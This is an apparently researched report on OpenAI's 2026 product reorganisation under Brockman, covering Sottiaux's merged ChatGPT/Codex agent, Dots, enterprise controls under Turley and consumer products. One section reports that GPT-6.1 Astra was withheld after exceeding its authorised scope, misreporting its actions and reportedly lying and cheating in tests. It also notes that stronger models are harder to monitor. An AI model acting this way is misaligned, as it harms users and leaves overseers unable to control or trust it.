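The case for Sottiaux starts with a WIRED article. The Key Executives, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI was merging ChatGPT, Codex and the API into "a single core product team". Other summaries of the article are vaguer. EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences* refers to "a single product team", and The Next Web to "a single product organisation". Those phrases could also describe Brockman's whole organisation, in which ChatGPT could sit anywhere. But The Decoder, also working from WIRED, wrote that Sottiaux would lead the central team and was working on the super app that would combine Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas. Nolan's article in Fortune likewise called him the boss of the super app.

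Brockman's plan also suggests that Sottiaux was given ChatGPT. Brockman had told the staff that ChatGPT and Codex would become one product, and Sottiaux already ran Codex and now led the core products division. Giving ChatGPT to somebody else would have put the two products under separate leaders when the reorganisation was supposed to combine them.

The best evidence for Alexander comes from Field, who had read the memo. In August, on The Verge's podcast Decoder (unrelated to the news site The Decoder), Field listed "all of consumer" among the parts of OpenAI that Brockman controlled, and said it covered health, commerce, personal finance, ChatGPT and other consumer products.

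This is hard to dismiss because Field knew the memo, and OpenAI could have moved ChatGPT between May and August. But Field was speaking in conversation about how much power Brockman had gathered. Brockman was in charge of ChatGPT whichever division it belonged to, so a slip would not have affected the point. The list was also loose in leaving out the enterprise division, which Field had mentioned a few minutes earlier.

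That same month, Hinchliffe (2026) described Alexander's job more narrowly in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, writing that Alexander "leads consumer verticals". A vertical is a product or business for one particular field, such as health or personal finance. People use ChatGPT for almost anything, so the phrase would be a strange way to describe someone who ran the whole app. Hinchliffe mentioned Alexander only in passing in an article about women leaving OpenAI's top jobs, so her wording is not decisive either, but it fits the May reports better than Field's list does.

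Turley has the weakest claim. It seems to rest on reporters' habit of identifying people by the job they are leaving. TokenFeed wrote that "Nick Turley, ChatGPT's lead, takes enterprise", which could be misread to mean that he would do both jobs. The Decoder called him "previously Head of ChatGPT", and The Next Web used the past tense for his time in charge of ChatGPT's growth. He probably kept some responsibility for the versions of ChatGPT that companies buy, but that is a much smaller role than the one he had.

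None of these outlets is reliable enough on job titles for its wording alone to settle who ran ChatGPT. The Decoder wrongly called Sottiaux "Codex CEO", and The Next Web named Weil as the head of Sora, which was Peebles's job. But taken together, the reports and the logic of the merger make it most likely that Sottiaux ran ChatGPT itself and Alexander ran the health, shopping and finance products that people use within it.

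That leaves it unclear who makes some of the decisions involved in running ChatGPT. Turley had handled the revolt over the removal of GPT-4o. Under the new structure, choosing which models appear in the app seems to be Sottiaux's job. But the people most upset by that model's removal were individual consumers, who are Alexander's customers, and any fall in use would show up first in the figures that Raji's data scientists collect. It is also unclear who sets subscription prices, which affect Sottiaux's product, Alexander's customers and Raji's growth targets. The reports of the memo don't mention pricing.

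PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported in July that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT business. The report is correct but doesn't help to choose among Sottiaux, Turley and Alexander, who all worked under him.

### What OpenAI confirmed

The Verge wrote that OpenAI had "announced" the reorganisation, and so did AIChief's *OpenAI Reshuffles Leaders to Conquer AI Agent Race*, a rewrite of The Verge's story. Both articles were based on the memo Brockman had written for the staff. OpenAI's reported comments to the press were about Simo, though in making them the company also acknowledged the reorganisation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told TechCrunch that she had worked with Brockman on the changes and that it expected her to return, but it gave no date.

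In May, the memo was therefore the source for both the division of work and Brockman's reasons for it. The memo itself is well attested, since two reporters at competing publications saw it and The Next Web credits WIRED with the same sentence about merging ChatGPT and Codex that The Verge quoted. Some of the individual jobs are better confirmed than others. Nolan and Hinchliffe later described Sottiaux and Alexander in roles that match the chart. The August account of Raji's portfolio adds little independent support, because it came from Field, who had also reported the memo.

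OpenAI's statement about Simo was hard to reconcile with Brockman's promotion. He had been standing in for her since April, and the memo made him the official head of products. Even if Simo returned, he would remain permanently in charge of a large part of her old job. At the peak of that job, two-thirds of the organisation had reported up to her, according to Hinchliffe. The April arrangements had also given the business half of her work to others, and The Verge noted that some of those arrangements were still in place. OpenAI did not say whether she would return to the business half or be placed above Brockman again.

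The question became moot in July, when Simo moved to her part-time advisory role. Brockman had by then officially controlled the ChatGPT business for eight weeks, although PYMNTS presented his control as a result of her departure.

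## ChatGPT and Codex under Sottiaux, June to December 2026

At the Viva Tech conference in Paris in June 2026, Sottiaux told Nolan that OpenAI wanted the merged product to be a single agent that could answer a quick question, plan and book a complicated trip, or build an app to help someone's child learn trigonometry. It would remember what its user cared about and get better as it learned more. He called this a "personal AGI" and said Codex would be the engine.

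OpenAI's earlier public agents had done poorly. Operator, which could browse websites and fill in forms, never caught on. Sottiaux said it had come too early, because the models made mistakes when given much freedom and so often had to work in a restricted sandbox. He thought newer models could handle far more tools, interpret ambiguous requests and work with wider permissions because they followed the user's intentions more closely. Turley had explained the failure of ChatGPT's agent mode similarly. The explanation is plausible, but it also suits people who design products, because it attributes the failures to the models.

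Sottiaux saw no hard divide between personal and business use. He said that in both, the agent needs the right information and tools and has to act without taking undue risks. Nolan was less sure that customers would agree. Large companies tend to distrust platforms that promise to do everything, and people in the United States and Europe are used to switching between specialised apps. Western technology companies have mostly failed to copy Chinese super apps such as WeChat.

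### ChatGPT Work and the new desktop app

OpenAI took the biggest step towards the merger on 9 July, when it released ChatGPT Work. This agent inside ChatGPT can spend hours on a task and produce a finished document, spreadsheet, presentation or web page. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), also introduced a desktop app that combined ordinary chat, Work and Codex.

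A normal update turned the Codex app into the new ChatGPT app. OpenAI kept the old ChatGPT desktop app but renamed it ChatGPT Classic. In effect, ChatGPT moved into Codex's app, as Brockman had described in April. Programmers could set the new app to open in Codex and could keep the Codex logo as its icon.

OpenAI announced that every plan, including the free one, would get chat, Work and Codex on the desktop on the first day. Work required a paid plan only on the web and on phones, where it went to the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans first and to Plus and Business over the next few days. The technology site tbreak reported instead that the agent features would remain tied to paid plans.

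OpenAI also reported that more than 1 million of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users used it for work outside software development. That is about a fifth, well above The Decoder's guess in March, although Codex had grown a lot in between.

### How the merged product handles a task

Sottiaux had shown a good example at the company event in May, when the technology was still available only in Codex. He had moved from Europe to San Francisco and thought the bread prices there were outrageous. He asked Codex to find the city's best loaves and list them in a spreadsheet with the bakeries and prices, which took five minutes. Then he asked for a web page, and about four minutes later he had a clickable map, according to OpenAI's transcript.

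Someone who wanted the same thing from ChatGPT after July would first choose a mode. Chat is faster and answers in the conversation, perhaps with a few bakeries and their prices, which is enough for someone who just wants to know where to go on Saturday. Work is meant for a job that "outgrows a conversation", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work Champion Launch Resources*. It would split the bread task into finding the bakeries, looking up each price, filling in the spreadsheet and building the map. The user can watch, answer questions and change the instructions along the way.

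The user could then publish the map at its own web address with Sites, a feature OpenAI launched in a test version the same day. A Scheduled Task could check the prices every month and update the map.

Work usually selects its own tools. On the desktop it can look up the bakeries in a built-in browser and operate other programs on the user's computer by clicking and typing. For private information it uses plug-ins, which connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Drive. ChatGPT uses a plug-in when the request seems to need one, but the user can pick one by typing "@" and its name. If the user wanted to email the map to friends, Work would need an email plug-in, and the user could require it to ask before sending anything. OpenAI also has a separate check, Auto-review, in which another model reviews important actions in connected services before they happen.

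Choosing the model was less automatic. Work ran on GPT-5.6 at launch and had moved to GPT-6 by November, according to OpenAI's product page, *ChatGPT Work*. Users still had a list of models and settings for how hard a model should reason. In September, Sottiaux admitted that he was tired of these settings himself and joked that people needed a doctorate in choosing models. But the backlash over GPT-4o a year earlier had shown the risk of taking the choice away.

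Codex supplies the underlying harness. To make the spreadsheet, the model can write a short program, which the harness runs. The harness then returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. A person who asks for a bread map is therefore using a programming tool without seeing any of the programming. Sottiaux said in May that code had become a tool for the agent and that the user doesn't need to know about it.

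Sharing the harness also means that an improvement made for programmers can help everyone else. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the updated Codex harness was 1.9 times faster than the existing GPT-5.6 version on Mind2Web, a set of test tasks on websites, tbreak reported. OpenAI also gave Codex a new way to preserve and retrieve context, according to 9to5Mac. In 2025, Sottiaux's team had worked on the loss of information during long jobs, a problem that matters as much for a long market study as for a long program.

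Work follows the same usage rules as Codex, so a complicated task uses more of a subscriber's plan allowance. In late August OpenAI restored five-hour limits on Codex and Work for Plus subscribers, according to a 9to5Mac headline reproduced in WorldPing's *‘The world seems to be ready’*. Subscribers who use up their allowance for a five-hour period have to wait or pay for more. The shortage of computing power that Brockman described in April probably contributed to the decision.

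### The end of Atlas

OpenAI announced the end of its Atlas browser on the same day as ChatGPT Work. James Sun of OpenAI gave 9 August as the "current targeted date" for the shutdown, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*. The company's help page, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, gave the same date. Atlas had existed for less than ten months. OpenAI also cancelled a planned Windows version, tbreak reported.

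The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) interpreted this as a reshuffle more than a retreat from browsing. That seems right for the agent. The browser in the new desktop app can open several tabs, download files and log in to accounts, and people who prefer Chrome can add ChatGPT as an extension.

It was worse for anyone who used Atlas as their everyday browser, because OpenAI told them to move their bookmarks to another browser such as Chrome. They had about 30 days to export the bookmarks by hand, and their browsing history would not move automatically. The help page was confusing about cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. OpenAI promised a way to export them "where available", but also warned that another browser could not import them.

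Sun thanked Atlas users for taking "a leap of faith on a new browser" and said they had taught OpenAI how agents could help with browsing. Michael Tsai quoted the message in the blog post *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas*. The closure simplified the super app, and Atlas was the only one of its three parts that OpenAI could drop without upsetting a great many people.

### Dots

On 29 September OpenAI held DevDay, its annual developer conference, in San Francisco. The company presented more than 20 products and features, more than at any earlier DevDay according to *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026). They included Space, a shared workspace for people and agents, and a way to run Codex in the cloud and follow its work from a phone. Dots received most of the attention.

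A Dot is a personal agent that can take on a continuing responsibility and act before the user asks, whereas Work starts when a user gives it a task. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* described Dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each one runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). People can reach their Dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack, Microsoft Teams or a voice call.

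Dots depend on the products that OpenAI had combined in July. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of the newsletter Ben's Bites, a Dot passes jobs to separate chats in Codex or ChatGPT Work and reports back. Talking to the Dot does not count towards a subscriber's usage limits, but the chats it starts do. With the bread map, a user could ask the Dot to watch for cheaper sourdough, and the Dot might start a Work chat to update the map and text the user when a price fell.

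The cloud computer brings back the idea behind Codex Web, which had already failed for Sottiaux. A Dot has an easier start because it can reach most of what it needs through plug-ins. But when Shipper tested Dots for a few days before the conference, it was still unclear where the work should happen. He and his Dot, Boo, both got confused about whether Boo should use its own computer, the browser in his main chat or a separate chat that Boo had started.

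Shipper also had frequent trouble with permissions and lost messages, and Boo often could not connect to the browser. He advised most people to wait a week or two. Yet he turned to Boo more often than he started new Codex chats. When he was rescheduling a flight, Boo warned him that the new time clashed with an unread meeting request in Slack.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had a better experience. His Dot, called Kicker, turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped with an insurance broker's form, which required finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton was more impressed with Dots than with the rival agents he had tried, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of his report. Both men write about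 technology for a living and have busy inboxes, so their experience is weak evidence of how well Dots would suit the average ChatGPT user.

Few of those users could try a Dot at first, because OpenAI started with the Pro and Business Premium plans, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that each person got one Dot and that OpenAI promised to let people control several later.

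Journalists disagreed about who Dots were for. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, called them the company's biggest consumer bet, while the summary of Newton's report described them as focused on work. Altman told reporters to expect a version for billions of people "someday".

### The Astra model that OpenAI held back

The day before DevDay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, the model that Dots use. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, on 3 September, when Brockman called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Wall Street Journal reporting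 cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended for both ChatGPT and Codex, "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions accurately, according to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

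These faults would be especially damaging in Sottiaux's products. Users can often check a chatbot's wrong answer, but a Dot with access to someone's email could send a message that nobody approved and then report that it hadn't, and the user might not find out for weeks. Altman and other executives spent part of DevDay assuring people that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which they described as much better aligned.

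Sottiaux talked about the decision in an interview a few hours after the conference. Dong (董) covered the interview for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn in *“重置之神”Tibo*, which includes a transcript translated with the help of AI. The transcript is therefore a better guide to Sottiaux's plans than to his exact words. It identifies the host only as Lenny, probably Lenny Rachitsky, who had also interviewed Turley.

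He said he was very proud that OpenAI had not released the model, and that the company could not gamble with safety when it was building for so many people. He also said that OpenAI uses some computing power to do an agent's task and a large additional amount to monitor the main agent for risky actions. Dong attributed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI's high standards for monitoring. Jain gave the more direct explanation that the model itself behaved worse in tests.

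Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in September that monitoring was getting harder as models improved, partly because a stronger model can solve a problem while writing down less of its reasoning, or none. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the older Sol model, Android Authority reported. OpenAI avoided the worse model but still built its most independent product on one that was harder to supervise than Sol.

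OpenAI soon filled the gap in its product line. At DevDay it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it said came close to GPT-6 Astra in coding and computer use. It released the next Astra in mid-November as GPT-6.2, skipping 6.1. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it second overall that month.

### Paying the makers of plug-ins

When the interviewer asked what people were overlooking, Sottiaux pointed to the business that other companies could build on ChatGPT. Turley had made similar plans in 2025, but Sottiaux said OpenAI would also pay the makers of heavily used plug-ins a share of revenue. He said OpenAI was still introducing the payments, and Dong's summary gives no percentages.

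ChatGPT would also recommend plug-ins during conversations. Sottiaux said OpenAI would judge them by quality and by retention, the share of people who keep using a plug-in after first trying it. ChatGPT would stop recommending plug-ins that did badly. Retention is harder to fake than downloads, and it gives developers a reason to build plug-ins that are useful rather than ones that merely look good in a directory. It could be unfair to plug-ins that people need only occasionally, such as one for filing a tax return, unless OpenAI measures it over a long enough period.

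Developers have a bigger reason to be careful, because OpenAI would run the directory, control the recommendations and measure the retention while also making its own products. Sottiaux used Notion, an app for notes and documents, as an example of a service that would have to cope with heavy traffic from agents. On the same day, OpenAI launched document tools that Shipper described as a replacement for Notion, Google Docs and Microsoft Word. A company like Notion could earn money from a ChatGPT plug-in while losing customers to ChatGPT.

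OpenAI also let people use their ChatGPT subscription allowance in other companies' apps, beginning with about 15 partners by Shipper's count and 16 by Sottiaux's. A small company that joined could offer AI features without paying for all the computing power itself.

Sottiaux advised developers to imagine that everything would be about ten times better within a year and to build for that. He expected agents to carry out most internet activity. He was impatient with people who designed elaborate loops to keep agents working, because he thought a system that learns from its user would make such loops unnecessary. He had repeatedly built up larger teams of agents himself, then shrunk them when a better model arrived and a single agent could do everything. He had said much the same about harnesses early in the year.

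### How close OpenAI came to one product

By early December, OpenAI had partly achieved the "unified agentic experience for all" in Brockman's May memo. It had combined the technology and the desktop apps of ChatGPT and Codex, but people still had to choose among several ways of using them. The table shows the main ones, with access to Work as OpenAI described it in November and access to Dots as of 2 December.

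| Part of ChatGPT | What it is for | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Questions and conversation | Everyone |
| Work | Long tasks that end in a finished product | Every plan on the desktop; Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu on the web and phones |
| Codex | Programming | Every plan on the desktop |
| Dots | Continuing responsibilities, with jobs passed to Work or Codex | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise |

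Sottiaux told his interviewer that users liked what Work could do but sometimes wanted Chat because it was quicker and easier to use. He said OpenAI had heard their complaints and would merge the two modes. Users would also no longer have to choose a mode at the start, when they often can't tell whether a question will turn into a long task. But OpenAI's product page still presented ChatGPT Work under its own name in November, so the company had apparently not merged the modes by then.

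Sottiaux also said OpenAI would eventually build everything that Dots can do into ChatGPT for all of its users, whom he put at about 1.2 billion. (The Chinese transcript has "Docs", but Dong's summary has "Dots", which makes more sense.) He wanted the rest of ChatGPT to follow the example of Dots, which had no list of models and almost nothing to configure. Shipper, however, found that Dots made ChatGPT more complicated, and he worried that by adding so much at once OpenAI would lose the simplicity that had made Codex good. Both could be right, because a Dot is simple to talk to but is built on several other products, which the user notices when something goes wrong.

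Sottiaux said the first version of Dots was imperfect and that OpenAI would learn a lot from releasing it to Pro users. Two months later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and opened it to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's examples had also shifted towards household tasks. A Dot could notice that a recently bought television was now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approved, start a refund request. Dots were still unavailable on the free plan, so only paying subscribers could use the most advanced part of the "experience for all".

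## Enterprise products under Turley and consumer products under Alexander

Someone with a Plus subscription can connect ChatGPT to their own email and give it a task the same afternoon. An insurance company with 5,000 employees first has to decide who may use the agent and which files the agent may open for each of them. Its lawyers need to know in which country OpenAI stores the data, and a regulator may ask for records years later. The finance department wants a limit on the bill. Then somebody has to connect ChatGPT to the old system that holds the claims.

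Turley took over OpenAI's enterprise products about eight weeks before the company released ChatGPT Work, an agent that can send messages and change files and can therefore do more damage than a chatbot. Nvidia, Virgin Atlantic and other companies had tested Work before its release on tasks such as reviewing thousands of sales leads, SiliconANGLE reported. Their administrators could restrict its use of browsers and plug-ins, authorise sensitive actions in advance and limit how much employees used it.

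OpenAI kept adding controls after that. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list changes on almost 30 days between 23 July and 26 October. (Enterprise is the version for large organisations, and Edu is for schools and universities.) OpenAI doesn't credit the changes to individuals, and some of them, such as updates to Codex, belong to Sottiaux's division. It is therefore hard to tell from the notes what Turley personally decided, though they are a good record of what his customers received.

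### Permissions and records

Most large companies keep a central directory of staff and their groups. In August OpenAI let customers copy the directory once, through a standard called SCIM, and then assign whole groups to ChatGPT workspaces. It added the API in September. If an employee moves from claims to accounts, the company updates its directory and the employee's access changes with it. This also addresses the common security problem of former employees who can still log in.

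OpenAI made roles additive in August, so an employee has a permission if any one of their roles grants it. If the insurer switches off Sites, the feature for publishing web pages, for its claims handlers, a handler who also has a manager's role that allows Sites can still use it. To block that handler, the company has to switch Sites off in every role the handler holds. The rule makes sense for people who do two jobs, but an administrator could easily think that a single "Off" was enough. A month after that change, OpenAI added a tool that tests which models a particular employee can use and shows which settings are responsible.

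By default, OpenAI mostly turned on the tools for ordinary office work and left off those that could publish a company's information or collect more of it, though administrators could change these settings.

| Feature | Default for Enterprise customers |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Work | On |
| ChatGPT in Microsoft Word | On from 1 October, if the company's Microsoft administrators allow the add-in |
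| Publishing a Site to the public | Off |
| Tasks that start when a message arrives in Gmail or Slack | Off |
| Computer History, which records what an employee does in selected apps and websites | Off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, at its release | Off |

Work fits this pattern least well, because an agent with a browser can also send information out of a company. OpenAI probably judged that few employees would try Work if each company had to switch it on.

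Companies in regulated industries must also be able to reconstruct what their administrators and employees did. Since September, OpenAI has logged the changes that administrators make to the rules for Codex. A bank could use this log to find out who loosened a rule, but it would need the separate conversation logs to see what an employee asked for. Those logs are thorough enough that an employer can retrieve messages even from chats that employees have locked behind a four-digit PIN, a feature OpenAI added in October that removes a chat from the employee's history and search results.

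Employers and employees can also disagree about who owns a ChatGPT account. Some employers require employees to move their personal ChatGPT workspace into the company's workspace or deactivate it. OpenAI now gives these employees seven days to do so, and they can export a copy of their conversations first. Administrators cannot extend the deadline.

Where OpenAI stores data depends on the feature as well as the customer. When OpenAI brought Sites to more companies in October, it stored new Sites in the United States or the European Union for customers that had chosen those regions. Customers that had chosen other regions could use Sites, but their choice did not apply to the Sites they created. A company in Japan or India could therefore have its chats stored in one place and its Sites in another.

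### The Admin plugin and the cost of agents

Agents make a company's bill hard to predict, because one employee's long task can use more computing power than a colleague's whole week of questions. On 14 July, five days after releasing Work, OpenAI published advice on managing AI spending, according to its *AI Adoption* page. Administrators could set limits for the whole company, a group or one person. Employees at some companies could also see what each chat had cost in credits, though OpenAI warned that the figures were for planning and were not invoices. In September, OpenAI cut the charge for a minute of voice conversation from 5 credits to 1.25.

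The Admin plugin, which OpenAI released on 25 August, brings these jobs into ChatGPT Work and Codex. An administrator can ask which teams are close to their limits, look at one team's use and raise its limit in the same conversation, instead of moving between reports and settings pages as before. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026), the plugin translates each request into one of a fixed set of supported actions and reports whether the change went through. It works within the administrator's existing permissions, so a junior administrator can't use it to get around a restriction.

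Companies can also automate the work. The plug-in can send requests for more usage to Slack for a manager to approve or refuse. It can also grant access to a feature automatically if the request meets conditions the company has set, and pass other requests to a person. This would save a lot of time in a company with thousands of employees, but a badly written condition could give hundreds of people access before anybody noticed.

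OpenAI used the example of its own IT department, where an agent in Slack handles employees' requests for help. OpenAI reported that automated workflows resolved about 45% of these requests. The department cleared its backlog while the number of requests roughly doubled. Few customers will find this as easy, because OpenAI's employees are unusually comfortable with AI and its IT staff can talk to the people who built the tools.

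### Connecting ChatGPT to company systems

An agent needs a company's own information to be of much use there. In September OpenAI released a Data plugin that answers business questions, such as why sales fell in one region, and builds a dashboard from the answer. Other plugins connect Work to systems that companies already use to store and chart their data, including Snowflake, Tableau and Microsoft's Power BI, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work for Data Teams*. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that administrators have separate controls for installing a plugin and for giving it access to the underlying app. An employee may therefore have a plugin installed but be unable to read anything through it.

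At DevDay on 29 September, OpenAI also brought ChatGPT into Slack and Microsoft Teams for Enterprise customers. Employees can mention it in a channel and ask it to summarise a discussion or draft a reply. Everyone in the conversation sees the answer, but the connected accounts determine what ChatGPT can look up. If an administrator connects an account with wide access, the answer could include information that some people in the channel are not authorised to see.

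Hospitals have the strictest requirements. Since 1 September they have been able to connect ChatGPT to Epic, a patient records system. Doctors must sign in to Epic personally, can see only the charts Epic already lets them see, and cannot change anything through ChatGPT. The hospital should also have a Business Associate Agreement, the contract that American health privacy law requires from companies that handle patient data. OpenAI did not extend that agreement to every new feature, and it told hospitals not to put patient information into tasks that start when a message arrives.

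ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for hospitals, has many of the same administrative tools as ChatGPT Enterprise. That would fit a product in Turley's division, but it doesn't show who runs it.

Large companies also want software to stay the same for a while, and OpenAI was much worse at this. ChatGPT could look up a company's documents when someone asked a question, or it could keep a synchronised copy ready to search. On 14 August OpenAI disabled the copies that individual employees had set up, before it had replacements for several services, including Basecamp and GitLab Issues. It told companies that still wanted a copy of their Google Drive files to have an administrator set one up. By 16 October it had retired those copies too, so a company that followed the August advice had to change its system twice in about two months.

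OpenAI is also phasing out custom GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that Turley had called ahead of their time. In September it announced that plug-ins would replace them. It planned to let affected Enterprise customers start moving their GPTs on 22 September and to retire most of the originals on 11 December, though some customers have an approved extension until February. Plug-ins can do more because they combine instructions with connected apps, but employees who built useful GPTs now have to test and share them again.

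The desktop app has a similar problem. Since August, companies have been able to turn off automatic updates and check each new version before their staff get it. But OpenAI doesn't offer a slower, more stable series of releases or long-term support for old versions, so a company that holds back updates soon falls behind on security fixes.

### Engineers who install the product

Some customers need help from people as well as software settings. A forward deployed engineer is a programmer who works with one customer, often in its offices, until the software is useful to them. Palantir, the data analysis company, made the job well known. Fore (2026) reported in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* that other technology companies were adopting the role and paying nearly $200,000 a year.

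OpenAI started with two forward deployed engineers in 2025 and had about 140 by August 2026. Colin Jarvis, who leads them, describes the work in *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026). A Japanese customer had many old computer systems, and replacing just one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer might spend a day asking the payments team what must not go wrong, turn the answers into tests the next day, and later write some of the new code. Engineers usually spend about half their time with the customer, but in Japan and the United Arab Emirates they may spend 80%.

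The engineers on the Japanese project noticed that a model kept making simple mistakes when translating programs from COBOL, an old language still common in banking, into the newer Java. They told OpenAI's researchers and asked for more training examples of this task, which should give the next customer with COBOL programs a better model. Such feedback is part of the job. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advertisement for a post in London, lists changes to product and model plans among the measures of success.

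Jarvis wants to keep this team fairly small and leave most of the installation work to the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business that OpenAI controls. According to CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Launches $4 Billion Enterprise AI Deployment Venture* (2026), the company started with more than $4 billion and planned to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The Deployment Company is probably the joint venture that Lightcap moved to in April. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) called this a bet that helping companies use AI matters more than better models.

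The Deployment Company had only about 200 people in August, so most of them may have come from the firms it bought. Jarvis thinks a good engineer solves the problem completely and is no longer needed, but consulting businesses like this one usually do well when clients keep coming back.

Turley might have approved of all this, since he had said in March that he would bet on startups that work this way. But Jarvis's team was already about a year old when Turley took the enterprise job, and the Deployment Company grew out of other people's plans.

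### Turley and the people who sell

Turley is responsible for making the products that the chief revenue officer sells. Dresser was chief revenue officer when Turley moved to enterprise, and Dali Rajic replaced her in August. According to OpenAI (2026), Rajic leads the whole revenue organisation, which serves more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier. *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* (Garfinkle, 2026) described Rajic as one of the most successful leaders of business sales in technology. Rajic's first major hire was Brian McCarthy, who came from SpaceX as vice president of worldwide sales (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*).

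The insurer can negotiate a discount for 5,000 employees with Rajic's staff, but Turley's staff have to design any new kind of permission it wants. Salespeople often hear about the missing permission first. Dresser wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (April 2026) that she had met hundreds of customers in her first 90 days. Jarvis's engineers hear about it too, and Ojstersek places them between the sales teams and the product and research teams.

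OpenAI Marketplace, announced in September, is hard to place on either side. Large customers often commit to spending a certain amount with OpenAI, and this test programme lets some of them put part of that money towards software from OpenAI's partners. The customer signs a contract with the partner and is billed by it, with no online checkout. The programme mostly makes large contracts easier to sign, although OpenAI announced it among new product features.

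Turley has been much quieter than he was as head of ChatGPT, and seems to have said little or nothing in public about the enterprise job since May. OpenAI quoted its head of IT when it launched the Admin plugin, and it advertised *Intelligence at Work*, a broadcast for business customers, with Dresser and unnamed "product leadership". Nolan reported in the summer, after the Viva Tech conference, that Turley held the enterprise job. There has been no sign of his leaving since, so he probably still held it in early December.

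Some customers could fall under either Turley or Alexander. In July OpenAI started a programme for small businesses. Owners could use Work to turn a spoken note into a message for staff or to make training material from customer reviews, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT small business program*. A café owner who does this is a business customer, but has no IT department and chooses software much as a consumer does.

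### Consumer products under Alexander

Health is the best-documented part of Alexander's division. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, told reporters that the company had been preparing ChatGPT Health for about two years when it launched the service in January. Alexander therefore joined a project that was well under way. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) also reported OpenAI's estimate that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

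OpenAI has since offered the service more widely under the name Health in ChatGPT. In *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, EMARKETER doubted that people were ready to hand over their medical records. It cited an April survey of people who use ChatGPT for health by Tebra, which sells software to medical practices. Of those surveyed, 17% had uploaded blood test results, 11% had uploaded prescriptions, and 34% had never uploaded any health information.

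These figures are less discouraging than EMARKETER suggests. If only a third had never uploaded anything, a majority may have uploaded something, which is a lot for a chatbot. But the new service depends on people connecting a whole medical record and leaving it connected, which is a bigger step than uploading one test result.

EMARKETER also described a more serious problem with safety. ChatGPT's health service sometimes displayed an alert for 988, the American suicide and crisis line, when the risk was low, and failed to display it when users described plans to harm themselves.

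Alexander's staff could find such a failure and add a check to the health service, but they might not be able to fix the cause. If the model itself assesses a message incorrectly, the people who train it or Sottiaux's division, which runs the chat around it, have to correct it. The estimate of 230 million people dates from before ChatGPT Health existed, so all of them were using ordinary ChatGPT. Many people will keep typing their symptoms into the normal chat box because they already use it. Alexander can make the health service safer and still have little control over most of the medical advice that ChatGPT gives.

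Shopping depends on the shared platform in much the same way. A Dot that seeks a refund on a television, one of OpenAI's December examples, is effectively a shopping service, but it runs on the general agent. A personal finance assistant would need the same foundations, such as a secure connection to a bank account and a reliable way to ask permission before moving money. Alexander's teams can decide what a good refund or budgeting tool should do, but they can't safely release it if the underlying agent mishandles permissions.

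Their interests may also conflict with those of Raji's advertising business. Advertisers wanted better tracking tools before they would spend more with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI's New Revenue Officer Comes From Alphabet's Wiz* (2026). These tools show a shop whether someone who saw its advertisement later bought the product. They would be most valuable in shopping, where people are close to spending money. In health and finance, they could discourage people from sharing the records that make the products useful. Raji's growth teams need those products to attract users, so advertising and user growth can conflict even within Raji's division.

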